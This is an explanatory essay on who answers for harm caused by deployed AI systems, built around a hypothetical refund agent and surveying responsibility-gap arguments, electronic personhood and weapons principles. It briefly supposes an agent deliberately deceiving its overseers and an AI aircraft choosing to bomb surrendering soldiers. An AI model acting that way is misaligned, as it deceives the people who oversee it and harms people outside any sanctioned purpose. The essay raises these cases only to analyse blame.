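# Human responsibility for AI systems after deployment

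## Who builds and runs an AI system, and what responsibility means

Responsibility for AI systems is a topic in moral philosophy, law and engineering. The main question is whether the people who designed, approved and ran a system must still answer for harm it causes in use, when nobody instructed it to cause that harm. The current debate goes back to 2004, when Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) calls the topic one of the most discussed in the ethics of AI. Much of the discussion is about cars and weapons, but a more ordinary example shows the structure of the problem better.

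### A night of wrong refunds

In a hypothetical case, an online kitchenware shop uses an AI agent to handle returns. An agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. This one reads the customer's message, looks up the goods in the warehouse's records, calculates the refund and pays it, up to 200 dollars at a time, without asking anyone. One Thursday evening, the warehouse switches to new product codes. The agent's instructions don't cover codes missing from the price list, so it matches each new code to the most similar-looking old one and keeps paying. By seven the next morning, it has overpaid about 3,000 customers and underpaid about 400.

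The developer is the company that trained the language model. The integrator is the software firm that turned the model into a refund agent by writing its instructions, connecting it to the warehouse records and the payment system, and setting the 200-dollar limit. The deployer is the shop, which uses the agent and decides the terms on which it runs. The shop's head of customer service read the test results and approved the launch. Its staff handbook lists a night clerk, who mostly answers the telephone, as the person "overseeing" the agent. The users are the customers. "Builders" is shorthand for everybody who designed, approved or integrated the system, which here includes people from three companies.

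Real arrangements are often more complicated. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), places platform providers and toolmakers between the model's developer and the deployer. One firm can also have several roles. If the shop had written its own agent, it would have been both integrator and deployer. The European Union's AI Act defines the roles differently. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name. The model company and the software firm would probably both count. IMDA also suggests dividing responsibility within the deployer, with senior managers setting the permitted uses and the limits on data, and product teams handling design, testing and monitoring.

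Machine autonomy is an agent's freedom to choose and carry out steps without approval of each one. The term does not imply that the agent has a will or a conscience. IMDA distinguishes autonomy from an agent's "action-space", the range of things that its tools and permissions allow. If the refund agent had had the same autonomy but no access to the payment system, it would have produced a list of wrong refund amounts but could not have paid them.

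Deployment is when a system leaves testing and starts to do its job with real people and real money. The software firm picked the agent's inputs during testing, but customers and warehouses supply them after deployment, including some that no tester thought of. IMDA advises a gradual launch with continuous monitoring because nobody can test every outcome in advance. Deployment also changes the scale of mistakes. A clerk who misread a code might have made thirty mistakes before a colleague noticed. The shop runs as many copies of the agent as it has customers waiting, all with the same model and instructions, so one misreading became 3,400 wrong payments in a night.

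Meanwhile, the people who built the system stop watching it closely. During the trial, two engineers checked every refund. A month after launch, they are on another project and nobody has replaced them. Saving money is only part of the reason. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, and that agents act so quickly that it is hard to catch a wrong action before it does harm.

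### Cause, role, blame and liability

Who was responsible for the refunds depends on what "responsible" means, and the word has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them in 1968 with a story about a sea captain, which Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reprints. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, meaning that his role gave him duties. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane, and the courts held him responsible, meaning that he was legally liable. The captain always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. They may well have been in the causal sense, but a storm cannot have duties or be legally liable.

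Writers on AI mostly assume that adults are sane and treat blame as a separate category. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) does this and distinguishes causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. On its account, being causally responsible only requires having been *a* cause, which means that one's contribution was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the result. The new codes, the missing instruction, the permission to pay without approval and the decision to launch were together enough to produce the wrong refunds, and without any one of them the rest would not have been enough. The warehouse, the software firm, the head of customer service, the model company and the agent itself are therefore all causes.

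Under this test, a person is no less a cause because someone else is one too. People do not always reason this way. In the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still treated the developer as a cause of the harm even when they saw the AI as the main cause. But they gave the human user lower ratings when the scenario included the developer. That would be a mistake if they were judging causes, but it may be reasonable if they were judging blame.

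A person's role is what they are supposed to do. The agent has a role only in the sense that it has a task; Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot have moral or legal duties. The head of customer service had a duty to find out whether the agent was fit to launch. The handbook gave the night clerk a duty too, but Porter and colleagues say that a role should be assigned only if it is clear, suits the circumstances, is achievable with the support available, and does not clash with the person's other duties. The clerk had a telephone to answer, could not see the night's total and had no means of stopping the agent, so could not have done what the handbook required. Porter and colleagues also warn that the nearest human operator tends to take the blame when the wider system fails, because the operator's failure to step in is the easiest to see.

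A person is blameworthy for an outcome if it is fair to blame them for it because of what they intended, knew, should have known or controlled. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, and it can exist without fault. Johnson gives the example of a company that did everything possible to make a product safe but must still pay for harm caused by a defect. Porter and colleagues treat causing the harm as necessary for both blame and liability, but sufficient for neither. Johnson, however, thinks strict liability can apply to people with no causal connection to the harm, although the company in the example did make the defective product.

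In the refund case, a party can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. The warehouse helped cause the trouble but is probably not to blame if nobody had told its staff that a machine was reading their codes. The shop owes the 400 customers their missing money even if everyone who works there did their job properly. The clerk had a role and failed in it, but does not deserve blame for that failure.

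Responsibility also includes accountability, the duty to explain one's decisions to others and to accept the consequences, whether or not one is to blame. Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example of a driver who has badly damaged your parked car and tells you so. You should not blame the driver yet, because a small boy may have run into the road, or the steering of a well-kept car may have failed. But you can expect an explanation, and you can fairly criticise a driver who shrugs and walks off. For Duff, the duty to answer comes first, and blame follows only if the answer is missing or inadequate.

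Gardner (2008) goes further in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, and argues that the ability to give an account of oneself is the basic kind of responsibility and that Hart was wrong to value it mainly for its bearing on blame and punishment. By either standard, the head of customer service owes the underpaid customers an explanation on Friday morning, before anyone has worked out whether the launch was careless.

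### Control and knowledge

Fair blame traditionally has two conditions, which Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces through Hart back to Aristotle. A person must be able to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and to direct their own behaviour. Duff shows how each condition can fail using the example of a visitor who knocks over a Ming vase in your hall. If a running child pushed the visitor into the vase, the visitor lacked control. If somebody had just put the vase behind a door, and the visitor opened the door with no reason to expect anything there, the visitor lacked knowledge. In both cases the visitor is a cause of the breakage, but blaming them would be unfair.

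Both excuses have limits. Ignorance excuses only people who could not have been expected to know better. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and causes an accident, unaware of the rule against it. Ignorance does not excuse the driver, because drivers have a duty to know the rule. The people who built the refund agent did not know about the new codes, but if the warehouse changes its codes every spring, the software firm should have expected new ones.

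Control can also come before the harm. Duff's driver cannot avoid the collision once the steering has failed, but is still to blame if the car had gone without regular checks. The head of customer service was asleep at three in the morning and controlled nothing then, but a month earlier had controlled whether the agent would launch and on what terms. Matthias argues that machines that keep learning prevent both conditions from being met. Whether he is right depends largely on how far back one may look for control.

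### Four gaps instead of one

If responsibility has several senses, it can also go missing in several ways. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four.

A culpability gap opens when something avoidable goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a car with an automated driving system. One firm makes the car, another its digital systems, and a third the learning component. Other drivers' journeys supply data, and public agencies set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. The car crashes, and none of these parties could have predicted or prevented the crash alone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that bureaucracies and corporations produced this problem long before learning machines did. The gap matters because people who can count on an excuse have less reason to take care, and because victims are less likely to get compensation.

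The moral accountability gap concerns the explanations people can give one another. A doctor who uses a diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient why it produced a result, and the system's designers may not fully know either. Secrecy can have the same effect when a vendor understands its product but declines to discuss it. When a customer at the shop asks why she got 11 dollars back for a 60-dollar pan, the staff can read her the figure but cannot explain it.

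Public bodies owe more formal explanations, to a forum that can question and judge them. A public accountability gap arises when discretion moves from case workers to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors, whose work the public does not see. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not say why their systems for allocating welfare benefits in some US states had failed. The shop has no such public duty, but a city would if it used the same agent to pay housing benefit.

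The active responsibility gap can exist before anything goes wrong. People may not see their duty to prevent harm, or may see it but lack the ability or motivation to act on it. A manager at a technology company may believe that a convenient product benefits the public and that its effects on privacy are not her concern. Soldiers may know the law of war and still misuse a new weapon because they lack training or are under pressure from their superiors. If the software firm thought refund errors were the shop's responsibility, and the shop thought they were the software firm's, the gap existed at launch and would have existed even if the codes had never changed.

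The question "Is there a responsibility gap?" therefore has no single answer, even for one incident. Suppose the head of customer service had read a warning about unknown codes in the test results and launched anyway. Then somebody is plainly to blame, so there is no culpability gap, but the shop may still be unable to tell a customer why the agent paired her pan with a teaspoon. Suppose instead that nobody could have foreseen any of it on Thursday, but engineers can reconstruct every step by Monday. Then the shop can give the customer a complete explanation, even though nobody is to blame.

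The remedies also differ. Software that is easier to interpret helps with explanation but does little about a manager who thinks safety is someone else's job. A compensation scheme pays victims but does not settle how to prevent the next case. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favor "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole system of people and machines so that it responds to human reasons and at least one person in it understands both the system's limits and their own role.

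Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, separates six concepts of responsibility and uses the connections between them to find common sources of dispute. Such disputes also occur in the literature on AI. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous AI need not create a responsibility gap, but it uses "gap" only for cases where no one is a fitting candidate for blame or punishment. The chapter sets role duties aside on the ground that the developers of autonomous systems plainly have them. Its position is compatible with an active responsibility gap, which arises when people who have such duties fail to notice them.

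*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that when people assemble an agent from many parts, so many developers, platform operators and maintainers of add-on skills contribute to what it does that none of them is culpable enough to blame. It concludes that victims have nobody to hold accountable. That conclusion does not follow, because a person can be accountable without being culpable. Duff's driver with the well-kept car is not culpable at all but still has to answer for the damage.

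*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises another worry, that large numbers of AI agents will flood the economy with activity that has no responsible entity behind it, and that searching for a human owner may be futile. Part of this worry is about tracing the owner, which is a different problem from there being no owner. The Cambridge chapter illustrates the difference with chewing gum on a pavement. Somebody dropped it and is to blame for that, even though the person who steps in it will never learn who.

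## Whether a system that acts on its own can carry the responsibility

If a machine could be responsible, nobody would have to look for a responsible human. The idea is appealing in the case of the refund agent because no person took part in any of the wrong payments. If a clerk had made them, the shop would have blamed the clerk.

### Two kinds of autonomy

The word "autonomous" can make a system seem better able to carry responsibility than it is. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes two senses of the word. Something is autonomous in the negative sense if it works without human intervention, and in the positive sense if it weighs considerations against each other and decides on that basis. Machines are autonomous in the negative sense. A thermostat has a little of this autonomy and an AI agent that handles refunds has a lot, but having more of it doesn't make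 a device a fair target of blame. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution on liability for damage caused by robots, likewise describes a robot's autonomy as "of a purely technological nature", with its degree depending on how designers built the robot to interact with its surroundings.

A moral agent can understand reasons, answer for its conduct and feel the effect of sanctions. A clerk can see that paying a customer 11 dollars for a 60-dollar pan is unfair, and can stop for that reason. Afterwards the clerk can explain the payment to her, accept her anger and feel bad about it.

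Language models complicate the comparison because they are good at producing explanations and apologies. If the shop asked the refund agent on Friday why it had paired a pan with a teaspoon, the agent would give a fluent explanation and probably apologize. The explanation might not describe what led to the payment, and the agent would lose nothing by apologizing. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats this lack of consequence as decisive, arguing that blame has no point unless it can affect its target physically or mentally, and that today's machines can't be affected in this way. That capacity is not enough by itself, since a dog feels pain and we still don't hold it responsible when its tail knocks over a vase. The shop can switch the agent off and the software firm can rewrite its instructions, which might prevent the next wrong refund but wouldn't punish the agent.

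Other writers reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Porter and colleagues report that philosophers have denied that AI systems are moral agents because the systems lack sentience, consciousness, understanding, or the ability to act from reasons of their own. Porter and colleagues themselves argue that AI systems are not voluntary actors because they cannot choose not to act as they do. This seems weaker than the argument from sanctions. Current models refuse some requests, and if someone replies that training produced those refusals, a critic can answer that upbringing produces human refusals too. The dispute then becomes one about free will, which is unsettled even for humans. The argument from sanctions avoids that problem, though it requires assuming that today's systems do not suffer.

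### People or nobody

The usual argument for human responsibility runs as follows:

1. Only a moral agent can be morally responsible for a harm.
2. Present AI systems are not moral agents.
3. Therefore, if anyone is morally responsible for a harm that an AI system causes, it is a person or a group of people.

The argument concludes that humans are responsible if anyone is, and people often drop the condition. Ruling out the machine doesn't show that any human is responsible. Lightning is not a moral agent, but when it burns down a barn, nobody infers that the farmer is to blame. Because some harms are nobody's responsibility, concluding that the builders are responsible requires evidence that particular people had enough control and knowledge in the case at hand.

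Those who see a responsibility gap can accept both premises. Robert Sparrow did so in a 2007 article on autonomous weapons, which Deborah Johnson summarises in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014). Sparrow argues that it would be unjustified to hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical because nobody could be responsible for what they do. People often use the claim that machines are not moral agents to reassure others that humans remain responsible, but Sparrow uses it as part of an argument that nobody is.

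Johnson starts from a claim by the business ethicist Richard De George that those who build, program, run, own or manage computers are "the only ones who can be held morally responsible for results". Like the argument above, this claim identifies the only people who could be responsible, but it could be true even in a case where none of them is. Johnson tries to rule out that possibility, or at least to show what would have to cause it.

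### A gap as a human choice

Johnson first objects to how Matthias and Sparrow think technology develops. On her reading, they assume that each technical step leads to the next until engineers arrive at useful machines that nobody can predict or control. Research on the history and sociology of technology contradicts this assumption. Funders, regulators, manufacturers, journalists and the public all influence designs in different ways, and other designs are always possible. Johnson's example is a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense, which suggested putting less weight on robots that act alone and more on robots that support human decisions.

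She then separates two decisions that people conflate when they talk of a responsibility gap. The first is to deploy agents that nobody can understand or control. The second is to accept that nobody answers for what those agents do. Making the first decision doesn't commit anyone to the second. The shop can launch a refund agent that no one fully understands and still owe an explanation for every refund.

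The decisions are separate because, in Johnson's view, the responsibility at issue is accountability. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, she treats this as a relationship between an actor and the people entitled to an explanation. Shared expectations, job descriptions, professional codes and law maintain the relationship. The nature of a machine is relevant to these expectations but doesn't determine them. People might therefore hold manufacturers to account, divide accountability among several parties, demand explanations from the robots, or accept that no human is responsible. They would accept the last option because some actors had argued for it successfully. Johnson thinks there are good reasons to resist those actors, chiefly that human responsibility keeps pressure on developers to make their devices safe.

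This argument is convincing for accountability and liability, which are practices that a society can extend to new machines, as it has to cars and chemicals. It is harder to make for blame. A legislature can require the head of customer service to explain the launch and the shop to pay, but it cannot make her blameworthy. Similarly, if a town agreed to blame its baker for the hail, the baker would suffer but would be no guiltier than before. Matthias objected that blaming people who lack control is unjust, and a practice can be unjust even when it is widely accepted.

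Johnson cites writers who reject the requirement of control. Santoro and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that we already hold people responsible for outcomes they could not control, as in strict liability. But strict liability determines only who pays, so the example does not answer Matthias's complaint about blame. Nagenborg and colleagues argued in the same year that answering for dangerous products is part of being an engineer. Their reply is better because it rests on duties that engineers have before any harm occurs, though one still has to show that a particular engineer neglected them.

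A gap could also arise without anyone wanting one. The model company disclaims responsibility for errors in its contract with the software firm, the software firm copies the clause into its contract with the shop, and the shop puts something similar in its terms of sale. Every step is a human decision, so Johnson would be right that the technology did not force the result. But the customer with 11 dollars took no part in the bargaining and may find that nobody has agreed to answer to her.

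### Arguments for artificial moral agents

Some writers think a machine could itself be responsible for what it does. According to Johnson, John Sullins holds that autonomous robots could become moral agents. Thomas Hellström argued in 2013 that as robots learn more, it becomes harder to blame their developers and users and more reasonable to assign responsibility to the robots. On this view, robots can respond to praise and blame roughly as a program responds to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a numerical reward makes some behaviour more likely. Holding robots responsible would then deter bad behaviour.

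This captures one function of blame. If the only aim is to stop the refund agent from ever guessing at a code again, a lower score for guessing may work better than a reprimand works on a clerk. But a lower score also works on a draughts program, and no one concludes that the program is to blame when it loses. Johnson adds that Hellström's case ultimately rests on the human tendency to treat robots as responsible, which doesn't justify treating them that way.

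*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses a thought experiment to leave open the possibility that blame could hurt a future robot. Over a month, a scientist replaces your neurons one at a time with microchips that do exactly the same work, including providing sensation. If you could still feel pain at the end, then being made of silicon would not rule out feeling, and the idea of a robot that blame could hurt would not be absurd. But the example stipulates that sensation survives the replacement, which a person who thinks silicon cannot feel will deny. It also concerns chips that copy a brain, which a language model does not. Still, the example puts some burden of proof on anyone who says blame could never hurt a machine, and so does the history of moral practice. The chapter notes that people in the late eighteenth century argued against rights for women on the ground that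 animals would have to get them next.

A company feels nothing, yet Porter and colleagues, like most philosophers they cite, accept that institutions can be moral agents, which raises the question of why a machine could not be one too. They answer that an institution's moral agency reduces to that of its members, who are voluntary actors. A fine hurts a company because it hurts shareholders and managers, and when a company apologises, some person has decided that it should. The corresponding people behind the refund agent are those at the software firm and the shop, so the comparison with companies still leads back to humans.

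### Electronic persons

A machine might be liable without being a moral agent, because law can give legal personality to almost anything. A legal person has rights and duties under a legal system, as companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River do. This idea was behind the best-known proposal in the area, a 2017 resolution in which the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, a special legal status for robots. The most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

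The proposal was more modest than its reputation suggests. It was the last of six options that Parliament wanted the Commission to study, after compulsory insurance and several kinds of compensation fund. In the same resolution, Parliament stated that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. It also suggested that a trainer's responsibility should increase with the robot's ability to learn and the length of its training. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that a robot's autonomy releases its maker from responsibility. Parliament's practical concern was that if a robot made its own decisions, the ordinary rules might not identify anybody who had to pay compensation. An electronic person with a registration number and money behind it would give the victim somebody to sue, without a long search through the supply chain.

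Critics replied that this would protect the makers. A firm could hand a risky product over to an electronic person, give that person a small account and leave it liable for the damage. Once the account was empty, the victims would have no one else to claim from. Something similar happened in the 1980s with the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up to manage the price of tin. The council ran up large debts, the price collapsed, and the creditors sued the member states. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no rule that made the members pay, because the creditors' contracts were with the council. Courts can hold the people who control a company liable in its place, but they rarely do, and they would have no precedents for a new kind of legal person.

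An insolvent human debtor can still apologise, or go to prison for fraud, but an electronic person with no money has nothing left that a court could take. It is also unclear what the status would add, since the insurance and the funds on Parliament's list could pay victims without it. The critics had grounds for concern, because one item on that list would have limited the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund.

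European institutions soon dropped the idea of giving AI legal personality. A European Commission expert group concluded in 2019 that devices and autonomous systems did not need it, because the harm they cause "can and should be attributable to existing persons or bodies", as quoted by CR-online (2019). Parliament changed course a year later, when the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) called legal personality for AI unnecessary, on the ground that harm from these systems is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Parliament adopted that resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Idaho and Utah have gone further and passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. The argument that an AI system is responsible for its own actions now appears mainly as a legal defence, such as the one Air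 Canada tried unsuccessfully over its website's chatbot.

### If the machine were a moral agent

Suppose that all these objections failed, and that the refund agent understood that it was cheating 400 customers, could have stopped, and minded when they complained. It would then be responsible, but this would make the shop and the software firm less responsible only if responsibility were a fixed quantity to be divided among them. The way we already treat two people who are both responsible for the same wrong suggests that it is not fixed.

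The nearest case is an employer, who can be responsible for what an employee does even though the employee is a full moral agent. Suppose the shop had hired a night clerk to pay refunds of up to 200 dollars, with nobody checking, and the clerk had cheated the customers. The clerk would be to blame, but under the doctrine of vicarious liability the shop would usually have to compensate them too, because the clerk was doing the shop's work. This is true even if the shop had chosen and trained the clerk with care. If it hadn't checked the clerk's references, or had left the clerk unchecked for weeks, it would also be at fault for that.

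A person can have duties because of something they aren't to blame for. The philosopher Trystan Goetze gives the example of parents in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. When a parent neither controlled nor foresaw what a child did, we don't blame the parent as though they had done it, but we still expect them to apologise, explain, discipline the child and clean up. Goetze calls this tie between parent and child "moral entanglement", and thinks that the makers and users of a computer system are tied to it in a similar way through their work. In Goetze's view, they should therefore explain the system's decisions, apologise for its mistakes and repair them, and replace the system if nobody can explain it.

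The comparison with parents also gives the other side an argument. Parental duties fade as children grow up, and nobody asks the parents of a forty-year-old embezzler to repay the bank. Perhaps makers would likewise stop being responsible for a mature enough machine. This argument would have some force for a machine that had left its makers' service and pursued its own aims, as grown children leave home and live by their own plans. But the refund agent still does the shop's work on the shop's terms, which makes it more like an employee of any age.

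Two accomplices can each be fully to blame for one act. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* notes that a person who orders a killing is morally responsible for it even though someone else carries it out. The killer could have refused, but that does not excuse the person who gave the order. The comparison fits the refund agent poorly, because accomplices normally know what is going to happen and want it to, and the people who built the agent did neither. The comparison does fit a builder who knew that the agent would cheat and shipped it anyway.

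The chapter has a better example for careless builders, in which an army officer gives a weapon to a child soldier, who kills civilians. The officer did not want this and could not control the child once the fighting began, but knew that something like it might happen, and most people would hold the officer responsible. If the soldier were nineteen, more of the blame would fall on the soldier, who would be old enough to know better. But an officer who sent a nineteen-year-old into a town armed and untrained would still bear a great deal of responsibility.

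Sometimes a second agent's action relieves the first of responsibility. If a shop sells a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer who then stabs someone, the shop is not to blame. Lawyers call the stabbing an intervening act, a free and informed decision by another person that breaks the link between the earlier conduct and the harm. But the earlier person is still responsible if their job was to prevent such acts. A security firm that leaves a bank's back door unlocked cannot excuse itself by blaming the burglar. The builders of the refund agent are in the same position, because payment limits and checks on unknown codes exist to stop an agent from paying out wrong sums. If the agent had passed thorough tests and then deliberately deceived everyone in a way nobody had reason to expect, the builders would be closer to the knife seller and might escape blame.

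The law can stop one party from avoiding liability by blaming another. In its 2020 resolution, the European Parliament called for several operators of the same AI system to be jointly and severally liable. The victim could claim the whole sum from any one of them, and the operators would divide the cost according to how much control each had over the risk. An extra responsible party would therefore give the victim another source of payment without removing any. California has pursued a similar aim by barring defendants from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

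### How official texts state the principle

Goetze, on the Blog of the APA, quotes a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation that summarizes much of this reasoning. According to the slide, "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". Businesses have ignored that conclusion, and computers now approve loans and sort job applications. But the premise can support a different conclusion, that whoever lets a computer make a decision should have to account for that decision.

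In 2010, a group of British experts drew up principles of robotics for two of the country's research councils. Under these principles, humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The most widely endorsed statement on this question concerns weapons. The states that have joined the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the CCW High Contracting Parties) endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in their *Final report* (2019). One requires states to retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and to consider this across the weapon's whole life cycle, which includes designers and buyers as well as commanders. Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. A third warns policymakers against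 describing the technology in human terms, which is also relevant to the dispute over calling misbehaving AI agents "rogue". The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* similarly states that the rules on sparing civilians bind persons, not weapons, even when the weapons select their own targets, and that the user's duty may be heavier when the weapon is more autonomous.

The UN principle makes better sense as a demand on states than as an inference. Because machines cannot take over accountability, states must make sure that some person still has it, by keeping a chain of command and by not fielding weapons that would break it. The word "since" in the principle could suggest that human responsibility follows automatically from the limits of machines, but the barn and the lightning show that it doesn't. Read as a demand, the principle is an example of the choice that Johnson described.

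So far, no treaty makes this choice binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference failed in November 2026 to agree on negotiating binding rules. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A group of government experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and the states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

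## Whether unpredictable behaviour excuses the people who built the system

It would be unjust to hold someone responsible for what a machine does if nobody could have prevented it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that the makers and operators of learning machines often cannot prevent what those machines do. Much of the later literature is a reply to his article.

### Machines that learn on the job

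Matthias begins with machines that don't learn. The manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, from which she learns what the machine will do and so can decide what happens. Candles come without a manual, but everybody knows how they work. Responsibility goes to whoever had control, so you are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles don't explode in normal use.

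Matthias illustrates how learning upsets this arrangement with a group of lifts in an office tower. The lifts learn from the building's traffic, and must keep learning because events such as a week-long conference on the 34th floor change where people want to go. They learn by trial and error, so some errors are inevitable. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

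The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a harm only if they could predict it and had control over what produced it.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns in use can, in principle, neither predict nor control what it will do on a given occasion.
3. The machine itself is not responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

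Matthias takes the third step for granted and spends most of the article on the second. He describes programmers gradually losing control. Someone who writes a conventional program can inspect and correct every line. An expert system stores its knowledge as readable rules, so its makers can still correct those. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to test it to find out what it does. If it keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. If it also works as an agent, out of its makers' sight, they may not learn of a fault until long afterwards. Matthias adds that society can't give these machines up, because no simpler program can do their work, so morality and law must deal with the gap.

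The refund agent fits this description only in part. Nobody can tell from its weights what it will do with an unknown product code, and it worked out of sight. But the model and its instructions stayed the same all night, and the software firm could have entered an unknown code during the trial and watched what happened. The second premise is much more plausible for the lifts than for a system like this one.

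### A weapon that chooses its targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft recognises that they want to surrender and bombs them for a reason, not through a malfunction, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who could be held responsible when there is no human pilot.

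He starts with the programmers, who are to blame if they were negligent. Otherwise, he finds two reasons to clear them. First, they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk by using it. Second, a weapon that learns from experience will make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

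Sparrow thinks a commanding officer is responsible for a weapon that is merely unreliable, just as an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He thinks the comparison fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. He also rules out blaming the weapon itself, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders don't control them but are too young to take the blame themselves.

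People usually cite Matthias and Sparrow together, but the two disagree about whether unpredictability alone creates a responsibility gap. Matthias thinks it does, while Sparrow thinks the gap opens only when the machine makes choices of its own. Sparrow likened a weapon that was merely unpredictable to artillery, and he thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like this. Anyone who doubts that today's agents choose in Sparrow's stronger sense can therefore cite him against Matthias.

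Sparrow's argument depends on the claim that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. The case of the dishonest clerk's employer is already a problem for that claim. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) find another problem in his comparison with children. They agree that sometimes nobody is fully responsible for what a child does, and give the example of the two ten-year-old boys who murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, assuming that the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But they have no doubt that Joseph Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for killings by the children whom their Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed.

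Kony wanted people killed, so his case is easier to judge than that of a builder who meant no harm. Simpson and Müller therefore add the example of someone who hands a learner driver the keys and doesn't go along. Learning to drive is a good thing to do, and the learner can nearly manage it, but letting the learner drive alone is still negligent.

### Which harm, and which kind of harm

Matthias's first premise requires people to have been able to predict the harm, but a harm can be described more or less precisely. Nobody could have predicted that the refund agent would pay 11 dollars for a 60-dollar pan early that Friday. But if blame required such precise foresight, it would hardly ever be fair to blame anyone for carelessness. If a man lets his dog run loose in a park after it has bitten two people, he doesn't know whether it will bite anyone that day, or whom, or when. If it does bite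 someone, not having known those details doesn't excuse him.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* applies this to self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Users cannot know where or when an accident will happen, but they can and should know that a car may hit a cyclist and that a weapon may kill civilians.

Matthias's examples support this reply better than they support his own argument. In one, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the flat and injures a small child. The galloping was a surprise, but any toy designer should have considered that a moving robot might run into a child. In another, a program looks for lung cancer in places with no pathologist, and its makers deliberately set it to give false alarms rather than miss a cancer. Matthias says that they are not responsible for the false alarms, and he may well be right that they are not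 to blame. But they foresaw the false alarms, so if they are excused, it is because they made a sensible choice, not because the program was unpredictable.

A kind of harm can also be described too broadly. "Something will go wrong" is true of every machine, and if foreseeing that were enough for blame, inventors would be to blame for any harm their machines caused. A reasonable test is whether the description would have suggested a precaution to a careful builder. "The agent will meet a code that isn't on its list, and will guess" passes, because it suggests making the agent stop at unknown codes. So does "the agent will sometimes pay the wrong amount for reasons we haven't thought of", because it suggests a limit on the night's total. People will still disagree about particular cases, and no competent person would have imagined some kinds of harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*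 concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain for harms of those kinds.

### One failure in a million

Builders can often foresee more than the kind of harm, because they can estimate how frequently it will happen. Suppose the software firm has sold its agent to many shops, which together give it a million tasks a day, and that each task has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure. Call that chance p and the number of tasks n. A run of n tasks without a failure has the probability (1 − p)^n, so:

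chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For one day, this comes to about 63 per cent. For ten days, n is ten million and the chance is over 99.99 per cent. The firm can reasonably expect any particular task to succeed, but it should also expect at least one failure within ten days.

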